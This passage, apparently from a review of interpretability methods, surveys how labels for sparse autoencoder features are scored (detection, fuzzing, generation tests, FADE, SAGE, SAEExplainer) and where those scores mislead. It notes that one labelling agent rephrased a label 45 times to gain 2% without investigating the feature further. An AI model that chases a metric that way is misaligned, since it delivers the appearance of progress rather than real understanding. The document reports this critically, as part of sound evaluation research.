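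Some of these failures would matter a lot to a user. Delphi also labelled one feature as responding to the preposition "on" when it responds to nouns about television, and a person who trusted that label would have written useless inputs. But the 38% also depends on demanding criteria. Seven labels failed because they overlooked an effect on the output, and Delphi's explainer had no evidence about outputs. Without that requirement, as few as 12 labels might have failed. Parkhamchuk and Payne also did the judging themselves, and other judges could have reached different verdicts.

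### Experts, an agent and Delphi on 27 features

To fix these failures, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent, a language model that could run experiments on a feature before labelling it. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, steer the model being studied, and write sentences to try to disprove its own hypothesis. When one feature seemed to be about video, the agent wrote sentences about music videos. They didn't activate the feature, so it concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence.

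They then compared the agent's labels for 27 features with labels from Delphi and from human experts. The experts were interpretability researchers who could test prompts and steer the model on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote both sets of automatic labels and scored all three sets.

| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features on which it scored best |
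|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

The embedding score comes from a cheaper test, in which a small model measures how similar the label is to each text.

The agent's experiments did not improve its score, and at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature it was not cheap. Parkhamchuk and Payne nevertheless found its labels shorter and more readable than Delphi's, and better for a human reader when they were right. More surprisingly, human experts scored only slightly above chance, even though they had better tools than Delphi's explainer and were trying to meet all five criteria with their labels.

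Delphi labelled one feature as the phrase "so far", and this label scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label specified that the feature fires on the first word of "so far", "thus far" and "to date", but it scored 59%.

The difference in meaning between the two labels can't easily explain that drop. Every text that contains "so far" fits both. A scorer that applied the experts' label faithfully would catch at least as many firings as with Delphi's, and its only extra false positives would be texts with "thus far" or "to date" on which the feature did not fire. Unless the test contained many such texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 must have rejected many texts with "so far" or accepted many unrelated ones to lose 38 points. Perhaps this happened because the label described single tokens, while the detection test used whole texts.

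The two labels are about equally useful for writing one input that activates the feature, since a sentence containing "so far" should work either way. The experts' label is better for someone who needs to know everything that activates the feature. The detection score ranks the experts' label lower, which is the wrong order for the second use and exaggerates the difference for the first.

### Whether the scorer, the features or the labels are at fault

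Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the scorer penalizes the qualities they asked the experts for. Experts who take the noisier weak activations into account add qualifications to their labels, and the scorer makes errors when applying them. On one feature, the experts' label about grammatical words in nonstandard uses did well in manual tests but scored 30.5% on detection, which is worse than guessing without the label.

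The agent's behaviour fits this account. On the same feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times trying to gain 2%, without investigating further. It rarely used its steering tool, because what it learned about outputs didn't raise its scores. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. The scores therefore probably depend on a label's style as well as on knowledge of the feature.

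Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that SAEs often split one concept over several features or mix several concepts in one, and that no short label can then cover all of a feature's activations. Their evidence is token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its single most common token. The best label for each feature averaged 91.6% over the three scores where that share was at least half, and 76.7% where it was below a tenth. They call this evidence weak, and it is, since each of those groups has only five features. Split or mixed features may lower the scores of all labels, but they don't explain the gap between experts and machines. On the five most concentrated features, which ought to be the easiest to describe, the experts' labels still averaged only 70.0%.

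The remaining possibility is that the labels themselves are the problem, since a description with many conditions could be correct but hard for a person or a machine to apply. The embedding test results are slight evidence against this, because the experts trailed by less than two points on that test, so their labels were at least about the right subject. But the embedding score is a rough measure, and Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between it and human ratings.

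Expert labels don't always score lower than machine labels. In EleutherAI's first experiments with these tests, in 2024, one researcher labelled 35 features by hand, and the group found that language models' explanations were similar to human ones. EleutherAI warned that people don't always write explanations with the aim of scoring well on detection and fuzzing. The SPAR experts were writing to different criteria, which probably explains much of the gap in scores.

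Two studies report much closer agreement between people and machines, though on other tasks. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of machine-written interpretations for 40 features without seeing the system's scores. Their pass-or-fail verdicts matched the system's on 38 and 37 of the 40. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, three people did the scorer's task for 30 features, making 450 predictions each. They agreed with the scorer, GPT-5-mini, 97.3% of the time, although the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. Neither study tested whether a scorer can handle a careful expert's label.

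Having people take the detection test with the 27 expert labels would show directly whether the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, is weak or the labels are hard to use. Scores in the eighties would mean that the scorer is the problem, while scores near 58% would mean that even people can't use the labels the experts wrote.

The study also covers only one layer of one model and one SAE. The same model wrote and graded the automatic labels, so it may have found its own phrasing easier to follow. Scores for single features are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 means all of it. When only the wording of the labels changed, the results for the two models tested were 0.82 and 0.93 with detection, but only 0.24 and 0.27 with fuzzing. When the researchers drew a new set of example texts,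 the detection results fell to 0.18 and 0.07, and the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were much steadier. The exact figures for the "so far" feature therefore deserve little weight, but an average gap of 27 points is unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

### Grading labels without reading them

If a scorer can get a good grade without using the label, the grade is not evidence about the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such shortcuts in the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Most of those Chen found came from the way the pipeline cuts and marks its texts. The activating texts are snippets of 17 tokens, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation falls on the ninth token, the middle one. The marks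 on these snippets therefore almost always include the ninth token, while in snippets where the feature is silent, a fixed procedure puts the marks elsewhere.

Chen wrote a rule that accepts a snippet whenever its middle token is marked. The rule uses neither the label nor the snippet's words, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9%. The language models that had read the labels reached 83.8% on the same tests.

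Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the pipeline's code and guess which version had produced them. If the marks in the silent snippets were placed randomly, the rule would score 88.0%, no longer clearly ahead of the language models. A second rule avoids this problem by only counting the marks, which are more numerous in silent snippets. It scored 96.9%. The current version of Delphi cuts its texts differently, but it always marks the same position in a silent text, and a rule based on that position scored 97.8%. Chen also found that 10 of every 50 test texts in Delphi had already been among the examples shown to the explainer.

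The data contain a shortcut, but scorers don't necessarily use it. The language models rarely followed the middle-token cue when it conflicted with the right answer, though only 16 items per scorer tested this. They may have made some use of the number of marks, but the data are inconclusive. Chen also tested whether the cues change which features look best, using a commercial model called Jev as a simulator on 49 features. Jev's average correlation fell from 0.478 on the stored snippets to 0.331 on ordinary text cut at random points, but the order of the features stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. On the ordinary text, Jev's score dropped to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. The real labels therefore carried information about where the features fire, though less than the original scores suggested.

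These cues can't explain the SPAR result. They work equally well with any label, so a scorer that relied on them would have given the experts' labels high fuzzing scores too. The experts' labels also scored badly on detection, which has no marks to exploit. Chen's result does cast doubt on a high fuzzing score reported on its own. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the best score a rule can achieve without the label, much as a drug trial reports results for its placebo group.

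### Testing features without labels

A bad score can come from the feature, the explainer or the scorer, and detection and fuzzing don't show which. Paulo and Belrose (2025) remove the label from the test in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. It appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*.

In their main test, a judge tries to find the odd one out among five short texts with some tokens highlighted. Four of the texts activate the feature at a similar strength. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. A judge who guesses at random will be right 20% of the time.

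Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves on 56 features from SAEs trained on a very small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the activating texts came from the strongest activation bands. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Their accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, which suggests that people can see some pattern even in the noisy part of a feature's range.

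Across the 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the human judges, though the people mostly did better. The label-based scores correlated less strongly with human success, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. A label can therefore score poorly even when people easily see the feature's pattern, or score well when they don't.

The judges were experts on SAEs, and ordinary users might do worse. The highlighting may also have helped the judges, because in the intruder example it falls on random tokens, and a judge might notice that it looks odd without understanding the feature.

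The intruder game would be a useful addition to the SPAR study. If people easily found intruders among the texts of the 27 features, the features would be clear enough, and the problem would be with the labels or the scorer. The game also provides a kind of baseline that most work on labels lacks. Paulo and Belrose conclude that people can often tell whether a feature should activate on a text after seeing a few other texts that activate it, without a label. To be useful for this task, a label has to improve on four examples, and Paulo and Belrose didn't test whether it does.

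### Rare features and the base rate

Even a fair detection score can mislead, because half of the test texts activate the feature, while almost no texts outside the test do. Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active on less than 0.1% of their data.

Take an invented feature that fires on 1 text in 10,000. Its label catches 90% of the firings and wrongly accepts 5% of the other texts. On a balanced test the label gets 90% of the firing texts right and 95% of the silent ones, for a score of 92.5%, well above Delphi's typical result. A million ordinary texts would divide like this:

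| | Fit the label | Don't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Feature is silent | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

Of the 50,085 texts that fit the label, the feature fires on 90:

$$P(\text{fires} \mid \text{fits}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.0001}{0.90 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0018$$

That is about 0.18%, or one text in 556. In the terms introduced earlier, the label has a coverage of 90% and a sensitivity of 0.18%. (Statisticians, and some of the papers on SAEs, use "sensitivity" for the 90%.)

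Even small error rates can make a label unreliable, and a test of ordinary size can't measure them. For the feature to fire on half of the texts that fit its label, the label could wrongly fit only about 1 in 11,000 of the texts on which the feature is silent. If a scorer correctly rejected all 100 silent texts in a test, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and at that rate the feature would fire on only 0.3% of the texts that fit.

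This problem has arisen with real labels. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) describes an attempt to replace part of a language model with predictions that another model made from feature labels. That part had 32,768 features, only 32 of which were active at a time. The paper calculates that if the predictions were right about 99% of the inactive features, they would still activate about 320 features by mistake, ten times the correct number. The actual rate for automatic labels was around 80%, which would mean more than 6,000 features activated by mistake. Labels with higher detection scores led to fewer of these mistakes and fewer missed active features, so the score is informative, but labels with good scores are still far less accurate than this use requires.

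Random silent texts also tend to make the test too easy. EleutherAI's example is a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but few random texts contain "stop" in any form, so the test hardly ever catches the mistake. The same weakness can hide a label that is too narrow. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of research papers, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 in a comparison with random other tokens. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which the random sample barely included. EleutherAI has tried drawing silent texts from similar features instead, which makes the test harder. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports scores adjusted for how often each feature fires.

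The 0.18% figure applies to someone who searches a large body of ordinary text for passages that fit the label, but not necessarily to someone who writes a new passage. Most of the 49,995 false alarms would probably be borderline cases, such as a text that mentions a harbour in passing and that a generous scorer accepts as being about guiding lights. A writer has no reason to produce those. Most people asked for a text about a lighthouse would mention one in the first sentence, and the result would resemble the strongly activating passages that the explainer used to write the label. If the feature fires on 80 of the 100 most typical texts that fit, a writer who stays close to the typical case can expect to succeed about 80% of the time, regardless of how many borderline texts also fit the label.

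A typical example won't help if the label omits a condition the feature requires. Someone given the label "the word 'stop'" might well write about a bus stop, a typical use of the word, and the feature would not activate.

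## Language models writing inputs from labels

A label like "the word 'stop'" can pass a detection test and still mislead someone who writes text from it. Several research groups therefore have a language model write new texts from the label. They then run the texts through the network and record whether the feature fires.

### Thresholds and control texts

In the version that *SAEExplainer* uses, the writer sees only the label. Its prompt asks for ten varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that should strongly activate the feature. The researchers run each sentence through the network and its SAE, and keep the feature's highest activation on any token. A sentence succeeds if this peak is more than half of the highest activation that Neuronpedia has on record for the feature. The share of sentences that succeed is the label's generative accuracy:

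$$\mathrm{GA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{t \in s_k} f(t) > \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\max}\right]$$

Here $s_k$ is the $k$-th sentence, $f(t)$ is the activation on token $t$, $f_{\max}$ is the recorded maximum, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The threshold can change the result a lot. Suppose the recorded maximum for feature 4117 is 40 and four sentences peak at 35, 22, 12 and 0. Two of them succeed if the threshold is half the maximum, and three succeed if any activation counts. A high threshold penalizes labels that describe the weaker part of a feature's range, because a sentence about a harbour beacon, for example, may fit the label perfectly and still reach only a moderate activation.

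The recorded maximum is also an unreliable reference point, because it depends on which texts Neuronpedia happened to store. For one feature in *SAEExplainer*, the recorded maximum was 2.97, but a generated sentence reached 12.44. The threshold for that feature was therefore only about an eighth of the activation that sentence produced.

Control texts help catch features that fire on almost any text, which would otherwise make every label look good. In *SAEExplainer*'s second test, the writer produces five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones, and the label passes if the first five have the higher average activation. This test is easy to pass for an SAE feature, because one weak activation on a fitting sentence is enough if the feature doesn't activate on the other nine. In one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, 63% of Neuronpedia's standard labels passed, but only 21% of the sentences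 written from the same labels reached half the maximum activation.

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) take their controls at random from ordinary text. They compare a model that has to avoid a concept to someone trying not to think about pink elephants. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a project on writing labels in a structured language, reuses their measure. The approach also works for images. In CoSy (Kopf and colleagues, 2024), an image generator makes pictures from a neuron's label, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on those pictures with its activations on control images.

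### FADE's four measures

Puri and colleagues argue that one score can't capture how well a label fits, so their method, FADE, reports four. They applied it to 1,000 random features from an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared Neuronpedia's labels with their own, which they made using an improved explainer prompt and cleaned-up texts.

| Measure | What it tests | Neuronpedia's labels | FADE's own labels |
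|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether texts written from the label activate the feature more than random texts do | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | Whether existing texts that fit the label activate the feature more than those that don't | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Purity | Whether the strongest activations all fall on texts that fit the label | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | Whether steering the feature makes the output express the label | 0.17 | 0.17 |

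Clarity is the generation test. It has no threshold and is based on how often a written text has a higher activation than a control, across all pairs of the two. A score of 0 means the written texts do no better than random ones, and 1 means they always have the higher activation. At a clarity of 0.43, the written text has the higher activation in about 72% of the pairs. Purity is close to what this reference calls coverage.

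Both sets of labels did worse on clarity than on responsiveness. For example, one feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with three wins under her belt", but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because a rater who sees the existing texts will agree that they mention a belt. But a writer who sees only the label will probably describe a leather belt, which won't make the feature fire, so clarity is low.

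This kind of failure seems to be more common for SAE features than for neurons. Puri and colleagues labelled neurons in the same layer with their own method, and those labels averaged 0.67 on clarity, compared with 0.57 for the SAE features. The SAE features still did better on responsiveness and purity. In an SAE four times as large, Neuronpedia's labels fell to 0.29 on clarity. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts so finely that it is hard for the explainer to name the exact one. A narrow feature is easier to recognize in a text than to describe precisely enough for someone else to write a matching text.

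FADE also included a baseline that most studies of labels lack. TF-IDF, a decades-old formula, picks out words that are frequent in one set of texts and rare elsewhere. Descriptions based on it scored almost the same as Neuronpedia's labels on clarity (0.42), higher on responsiveness (0.72) and lower on purity (0.53). Neuronpedia's labels were therefore about as useful as a list of keywords for writing an activating input. FADE's own labels did clearly better, so the weakness comes partly from how Neuronpedia produced its labels.

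High simulation scores didn't guarantee clarity either. Puri and colleagues took existing labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and selected the 10% with the highest simulation scores. These labels were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

### SAEExplainer's trained labeller

Texts written from a label can be used to test it, and the results can also be used to train a model to write better labels. *SAEExplainer* trains a language model to write labels from a feature's direction, without reading any activating texts. The model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand features, and a second model writes four texts from each candidate. The candidate whose texts reach the highest activation becomes the good example, and a plausible candidate with weaker results becomes the bad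 one. The model learns from these pairs to prefer labels like the good examples, and a second round repeats the process with the improved model.

The evaluation covered two layers in each of three models, with 300 features per layer that the labeller had not seen in training. Neuronpedia's standard labels come from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but the site can also produce labels with stronger models. The table gives generative accuracy for each set of labels.

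| Model and layer | Neuronpedia, standard | Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21% | 39% | 40% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 28% | 49% | 49% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 34% | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 28% | 47% | 50% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 38% | 35% | 44% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16% | 19% | 19% | 27% |

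SAEExplainer's labels did best in every layer. But in the two smaller models, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.5, without the special training, achieved at least three quarters of SAEExplainer's improvement over the standard labels. The training mattered more in Gemma 2 27B. Sentences written from even the best labels failed about half the time.

The clearest case is the Dart feature, number 1943 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia's label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The writer used this label to produce a sentence about putting a button inside an HTML template, and the feature's activation on that sentence was zero. SAEExplainer's label named the Dart programming language, its core library and several terms that Dart programmers use. A sentence written from that label produced an activation of 135.5, above the recorded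 maximum of 80.6.

Like the old label, GPT-5's label for a Llama feature was too broad, though less obviously so. The feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and GPT-5 had labelled it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". That is a sensible generalization, since "Hates" is such a verb, but the feature did not activate on a sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends".

Small additions to a label can greatly increase the share of sentences written from it that succeed. After the first stage of training, the labeller described another feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the sentences written from this label succeeded. After the next stage, the label also mentioned shipbuilding, ship classes and what became of the ships, and 80% succeeded. The final label added references to the Royal Navy and to cancelled orders, and every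 sentence succeeded.

Training on this signal is risky because the test rewards labels that name one reliable trigger and ignore everything else the feature does. It measures sensitivity but not coverage. Of the three invented labels for feature 4117, the narrow "mentions of lighthouses" would score highest. *SAEExplainer* offers some evidence of this problem. When the labeller could choose from ten candidates per feature instead of two, generative accuracy rose, but the labels became worse at describing the feature's effect on the output. The paper's explanation is that choosing by activation narrows what the labels cover.

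### SAGE's experiments

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, let the labeller experiment on each feature instead of training it. SAGE is an agent made up of several copies of GPT-5 with different roles. One copy reads the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and proposes several explanations. For each explanation, the agent writes a text that should activate the feature, runs it through the network and checks the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries a different text. Once the agent has accepted or rejected every explanation, or has run out of turns, it combines the accepted ones into a label.

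One feature in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature was about locks in computer code, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The agent tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", which didn't activate the feature, so it added to the label that everyday uses of "lock" don't count. A labeller that reads only activating texts can't discover such limits, because its sample contains no texts that fail to activate the feature.

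Han and colleagues tested ten features in each of four layers of three models, 120 features in all. GPT-5 wrote the Neuronpedia labels too, so the comparison isolates the value of the experiments. The threshold was again half the maximum, this time the maximum over the ten texts that the agent had read. They also computed a version of the 2023 simulation score. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

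| Model | Sentences that succeed, Neuronpedia | Sentences that succeed, SAGE | Simulation score, Neuronpedia | Simulation score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 31% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17% | 40% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 72% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Across all 120 features, the experiments raised the success rate from 30% to 59%, but the simulation score only from 0.64 to 0.71. For Qwen3, the two sets of labels would have seemed about equally good from their simulation scores alone. The sample is small, though, and with ten features in a layer, a single feature can move that layer's average by ten points.

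The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built also ran experiments, and it scored slightly below Delphi on detection. The two results are consistent if experiments mainly teach an agent where a feature stops firing. That helps a writer, who would otherwise waste sentences on "won't" and "don't". It makes little difference in a detection test, because random texts on which the feature doesn't fire are rarely near that boundary.

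SAGE's labels can be hard for people to read. The full label for the "can't" feature describes it as "orthography/punctuation/newline robust" with "occasional spillover". A language model can pick out the one useful word, but a person may have to read the label twice.

### Writing from examples instead of labels

When texts written from a label fail to activate the feature, the label may be wrong or the feature may be erratic. Tian, Tian and Hu designed a sensitivity test in which GPT-4.1-mini writes close imitations of fifteen marked examples without seeing a label. If the feature doesn't activate on these imitations, a wrong label can't be the cause.

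Using both tests on the same feature would give a diagnosis:

| Texts written from the label | Texts written from examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly activate the feature | Mostly activate the feature | The label and the feature are both reliable |
| Mostly fail | Mostly activate the feature | The label is too broad, incomplete or wrong |
| Mostly fail | Mostly fail | The feature is erratic, or the examples don't reveal its pattern |
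| Mostly activate the feature | Mostly fail | The label names one sure trigger within an erratic feature |

*SAEExplainer* and *SAGE* report only the first kind of test, so their results don't show whether a failure came from a bad label or an erratic feature. The improvement from 30% to 59% in *SAGE* must come from the labels, since the features were the same, but the remaining 41% of failures could come from either.

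Tian and colleagues found that most features they tested were reliable. They compared SAEs of different sizes, all trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The average feature fired on 92% to 94% of the new texts in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and on 85% to 87% in SAEs with a million. The rate fell with size in seven types of SAE, including one designed to avoid the problems of large SAEs, and it still fell after they corrected for how often the features fire.

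These averages are probably too favourable to large SAEs, because Tian and colleagues had already filtered out 79% of the features in the largest SAE, compared with about half in the smaller ones. On the other hand, some failures were due to how the language model wrote the texts. Eight features with excellent interpretability scores never fired on the new texts, and for three of them this may be because the model began its passages with the trigger, leaving the feature no earlier words to respond to.

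The success rate near 90% can't be compared directly with the 20% to 60% typical of labels, because Tian and colleagues counted any activation as a success, not just those above half the maximum, and had filtered their features. Their preliminary experiments allow a better comparison. When they gave the language model an automatic label along with the examples, its texts activated the feature less often than when it had the examples alone. After reading some of these texts, Tian and colleagues attributed the drop to labels that were too general and imprecise. They don't report how large the drop was, but the labels seem to have hindered a model that could already see the examples.

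### Feature absorption

An erratic feature may have systematic gaps. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for a word's first letter, which anyone can check. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seems to fire on words starting with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085 fires on "short" and has taken over the information that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption".

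The cause is the sparsity penalty in the SAE's training. Every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S, so an SAE with one feature for each fact has to activate both features. If the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and each feature activates at strength 1, the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between them can produce the same sum at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours a "short" feature that includes the S direction and an S feature that doesn't activate on "short".

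Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy SAE with four artificial features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE learned each correctly. But when one occurred only with another, the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. To check the cause in the real model, they set feature 1085 to zero, and the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When they removed the S direction from feature 1085 first, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

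They found absorption in every language-model SAE they examined, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. Because of absorption, "words starting with S" can be the best short description of a feature and still fail on an ordinary example. A correct label would have to list exceptions such as "short", which a reader could not predict from the S rule.

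The generation tests are unlikely to detect absorption. They count a sentence as a success if any of its tokens activates the feature strongly, so "seven short sailors" would succeed because of "seven" or "sailors", even though the feature does not activate on "short". A test for absorption has to put one candidate word at a time into an otherwise neutral sentence.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, extend the idea to "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide one concept along an arbitrary line. In layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, one feature fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". A neighbouring feature fires only on "state". Each feature looks sensible alone, and the second has an accurate label, so the fault appears only when someone compares the two.

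DECODE is a visual tool for finding such faults and deciding what caused them. It shows an expert a feature's activating texts, labels from three explainers and their scores. The expert sorts a small number of features or pairs by hand, and a simple classifier extends those decisions to the rest. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features. In their final results, 45% to 51% of the features had adequate labels. Another 43% to 46% fired on texts with no coherent pattern, which is a fault in the feature. For 5% to 9%, the explainers had missed a pattern. Incoherent splitting affected fewer than 60 features in each expert's results.

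On these figures, better labels would fix few of the bad cases, but the evidence is weak. Each expert gave a final verdict by hand on only about a hundred features, and the classifier extended those verdicts poorly. Kim and colleagues compared all the verdicts with a reference set that one of them had labelled with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. The experts' own decisions also went against the feature about three times as often as against the explainers, though the tool had deliberately picked many ambiguous features.

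"No coherent pattern" also means only that the expert didn't see one. The test with examples could check whether one exists. If a language model can read the same texts and write new ones that activate the feature, there is a pattern. One of the experts asked for something similar, a box where they could type a text and see whether it activates the feature.

### From machine writers to human ones

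When a language model succeeds at writing inputs from a label, it shows that the label contains enough information for a reader who knows the subject and takes the label literally. People may lack that knowledge. For example, one of SAEExplainer's labels concerns password hashing in the programming language PHP with the bcrypt algorithm. A language model can write ten examples of this in a few seconds, but most people can't write any. People may also write less literally. Someone asked for a text about lighthouses might describe a beam sweeping over the rocks without using the word "lighthouse".

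In *SAEExplainer*, the writer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, does not seem to have done better with labels from its own family of models, though their phrasing might be closer to its own. Sentences written from Claude's labels succeeded at least slightly more often than sentences written from GPT-5's in all six layers.

A person might succeed where a language model fails, because in these tests the model writes all its sentences at once and gets no feedback on them. A person who could see the activation after each attempt might try an HTML button, get zero, and move on to other kinds of code until something worked. The label would then be a useful starting point even though no sentence written strictly from it succeeds.

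*SAEExplainer* includes one small test with people, who read texts instead of writing them. Three annotators each saw labels for 50 features. Each label came with two texts on similar subjects, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it at all. The annotators had to pick the text that activated the feature, and guessing would get 25 right on average.

| Source of the label | Average number right, out of 50 |
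|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, standard | 31.0 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT | 37.3 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |

The order matches the machine writer's results in most layers, which is some evidence that labels that help a machine writer also help human readers. With the standard labels, people did only modestly better than guessing when the wrong text was on a similar subject. No group saw a few activating texts in place of the label, so the test can't show whether the labels gave people more information than the examples would have.

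## People writing inputs from labels, and how long it takes

The most direct test of a label is to give it to a person, ask them to write a text that activates the feature, and time them. No published study seems to have timed people doing this with automatic labels for a language model's features. *Semantic Regexes* comes closest with a user study that measured how strongly texts written from labels activated the features, but it does not report how long participants took to write them.

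### Structured and plain-language labels

A semantic regex is a label in a small formal language, loosely based on the search patterns that programmers call regular expressions. A "symbol" matches exact text, a "lexeme" matches a word in any of its forms, and a "field" matches anything in a category, such as colours. A label can combine these in sequence, offer alternatives or limit them to a context. For example, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` matches both "expected to" and "expects to". GPT-4o-mini wrote both the semantic regexes and the plain-language labels used for comparison. The semantic regexes had a median length of 41 characters, against 139 for the plain-language labels.

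The 24 participants were AI experts who worked with language models at the researchers' organization. Each received labels for six features of GPT-2 small, three labels of each kind. For every label, they had to write three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss, a phrase that almost fits the label but should leave the feature inactive. The survey's worked example was a label about the length of prison sentences. "Spent four years behind bars" fits that label, and "spent four years living in California" is a near miss. Participants filled in the survey in their own time, apparently without seeing whether their phrases worked.

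The researchers then ran the phrases through the model and gave each person a score for each feature:

$$D = \max(a_1, a_2, a_3) - a_{\text{miss}}$$

Here $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the activations on the three phrases, and $a_{\text{miss}}$ is the activation on the near miss. The score uses the highest of the three because the way a model splits text into tokens can spoil an otherwise good phrase. On 9 of the 12 features, people with the structured label scored, on average, at least as well as people with the plain one.

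The count is weak evidence for the structured format. Only about six people saw each feature in each format. If the formats were equally good, the structured labels would still come out ahead on nine or more features about 7% of the time by chance, and more often if ties count in their favour. The researchers describe the study as qualitative, and the phrases people wrote are more informative than the count.

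One feature fired on "expected to" and its variants. The plain label added that the phrase "is frequently used to indicate anticipation or prediction", and one participant took this as a condition for the feature to fire. This person offered, as a near miss, a sentence about someone who doesn't know what the phrase "expected to" means. The sentence doesn't express anticipation, but it activated the feature strongly because it contains the phrase. Another feature fired on times followed by "p.m.". Everyone who had the structured label included "p.m." in their phrases, but one person with the plain label took it to mean any evening time and left "p.m." out.

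Shorter labels sometimes led people to write less effective inputs. One feature fired on days of the week within full sentences. Its structured label gave only the category, and many people answered with a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The plain label mentioned "specific events", which led people to write longer phrases that activated it more. Details that seem superfluous can therefore still help a writer judge what sort of text to produce.

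Machine scores, by contrast, slightly favored plain labels. On a much larger sample of features from the same SAEs, plain labels averaged 0.86 on detection and structured ones 0.81. On clarity, which is measured using texts that a language model writes, the two were nearly equal at 0.70 and 0.68. Perhaps extra detail distracts people more than it distracts a language model. The models had also learned the structured format from a short description and a few examples, and they sometimes misread it. But the human study used only 12 hand-picked features, so the difference between the human and machine results may just be noise.

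The scoring has two weaknesses. First, only the best phrase counts, so someone whose phrases reach 30, 0 and 0 scores higher than someone whose phrases reach 28, 27 and 26, if both write a near miss that doesn't activate the feature. Second, an unrelated phrase, such as one about bananas, would do as well as a real near miss, because the score only requires the feature to stay inactive. A person can therefore score well without knowing where the feature stops firing, which is what the near miss was supposed to test.

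The study also can't show how much a typical label helps. The researchers kept only features for which both labels scored above 75% on detection, then chose 12 whose labels they had checked by hand. This selection makes sense for comparing formats, since a wrong label would mislead people in either one, but it excludes the bad labels that users would also encounter. No group worked without a label, so it is unknown how much even these labels helped.

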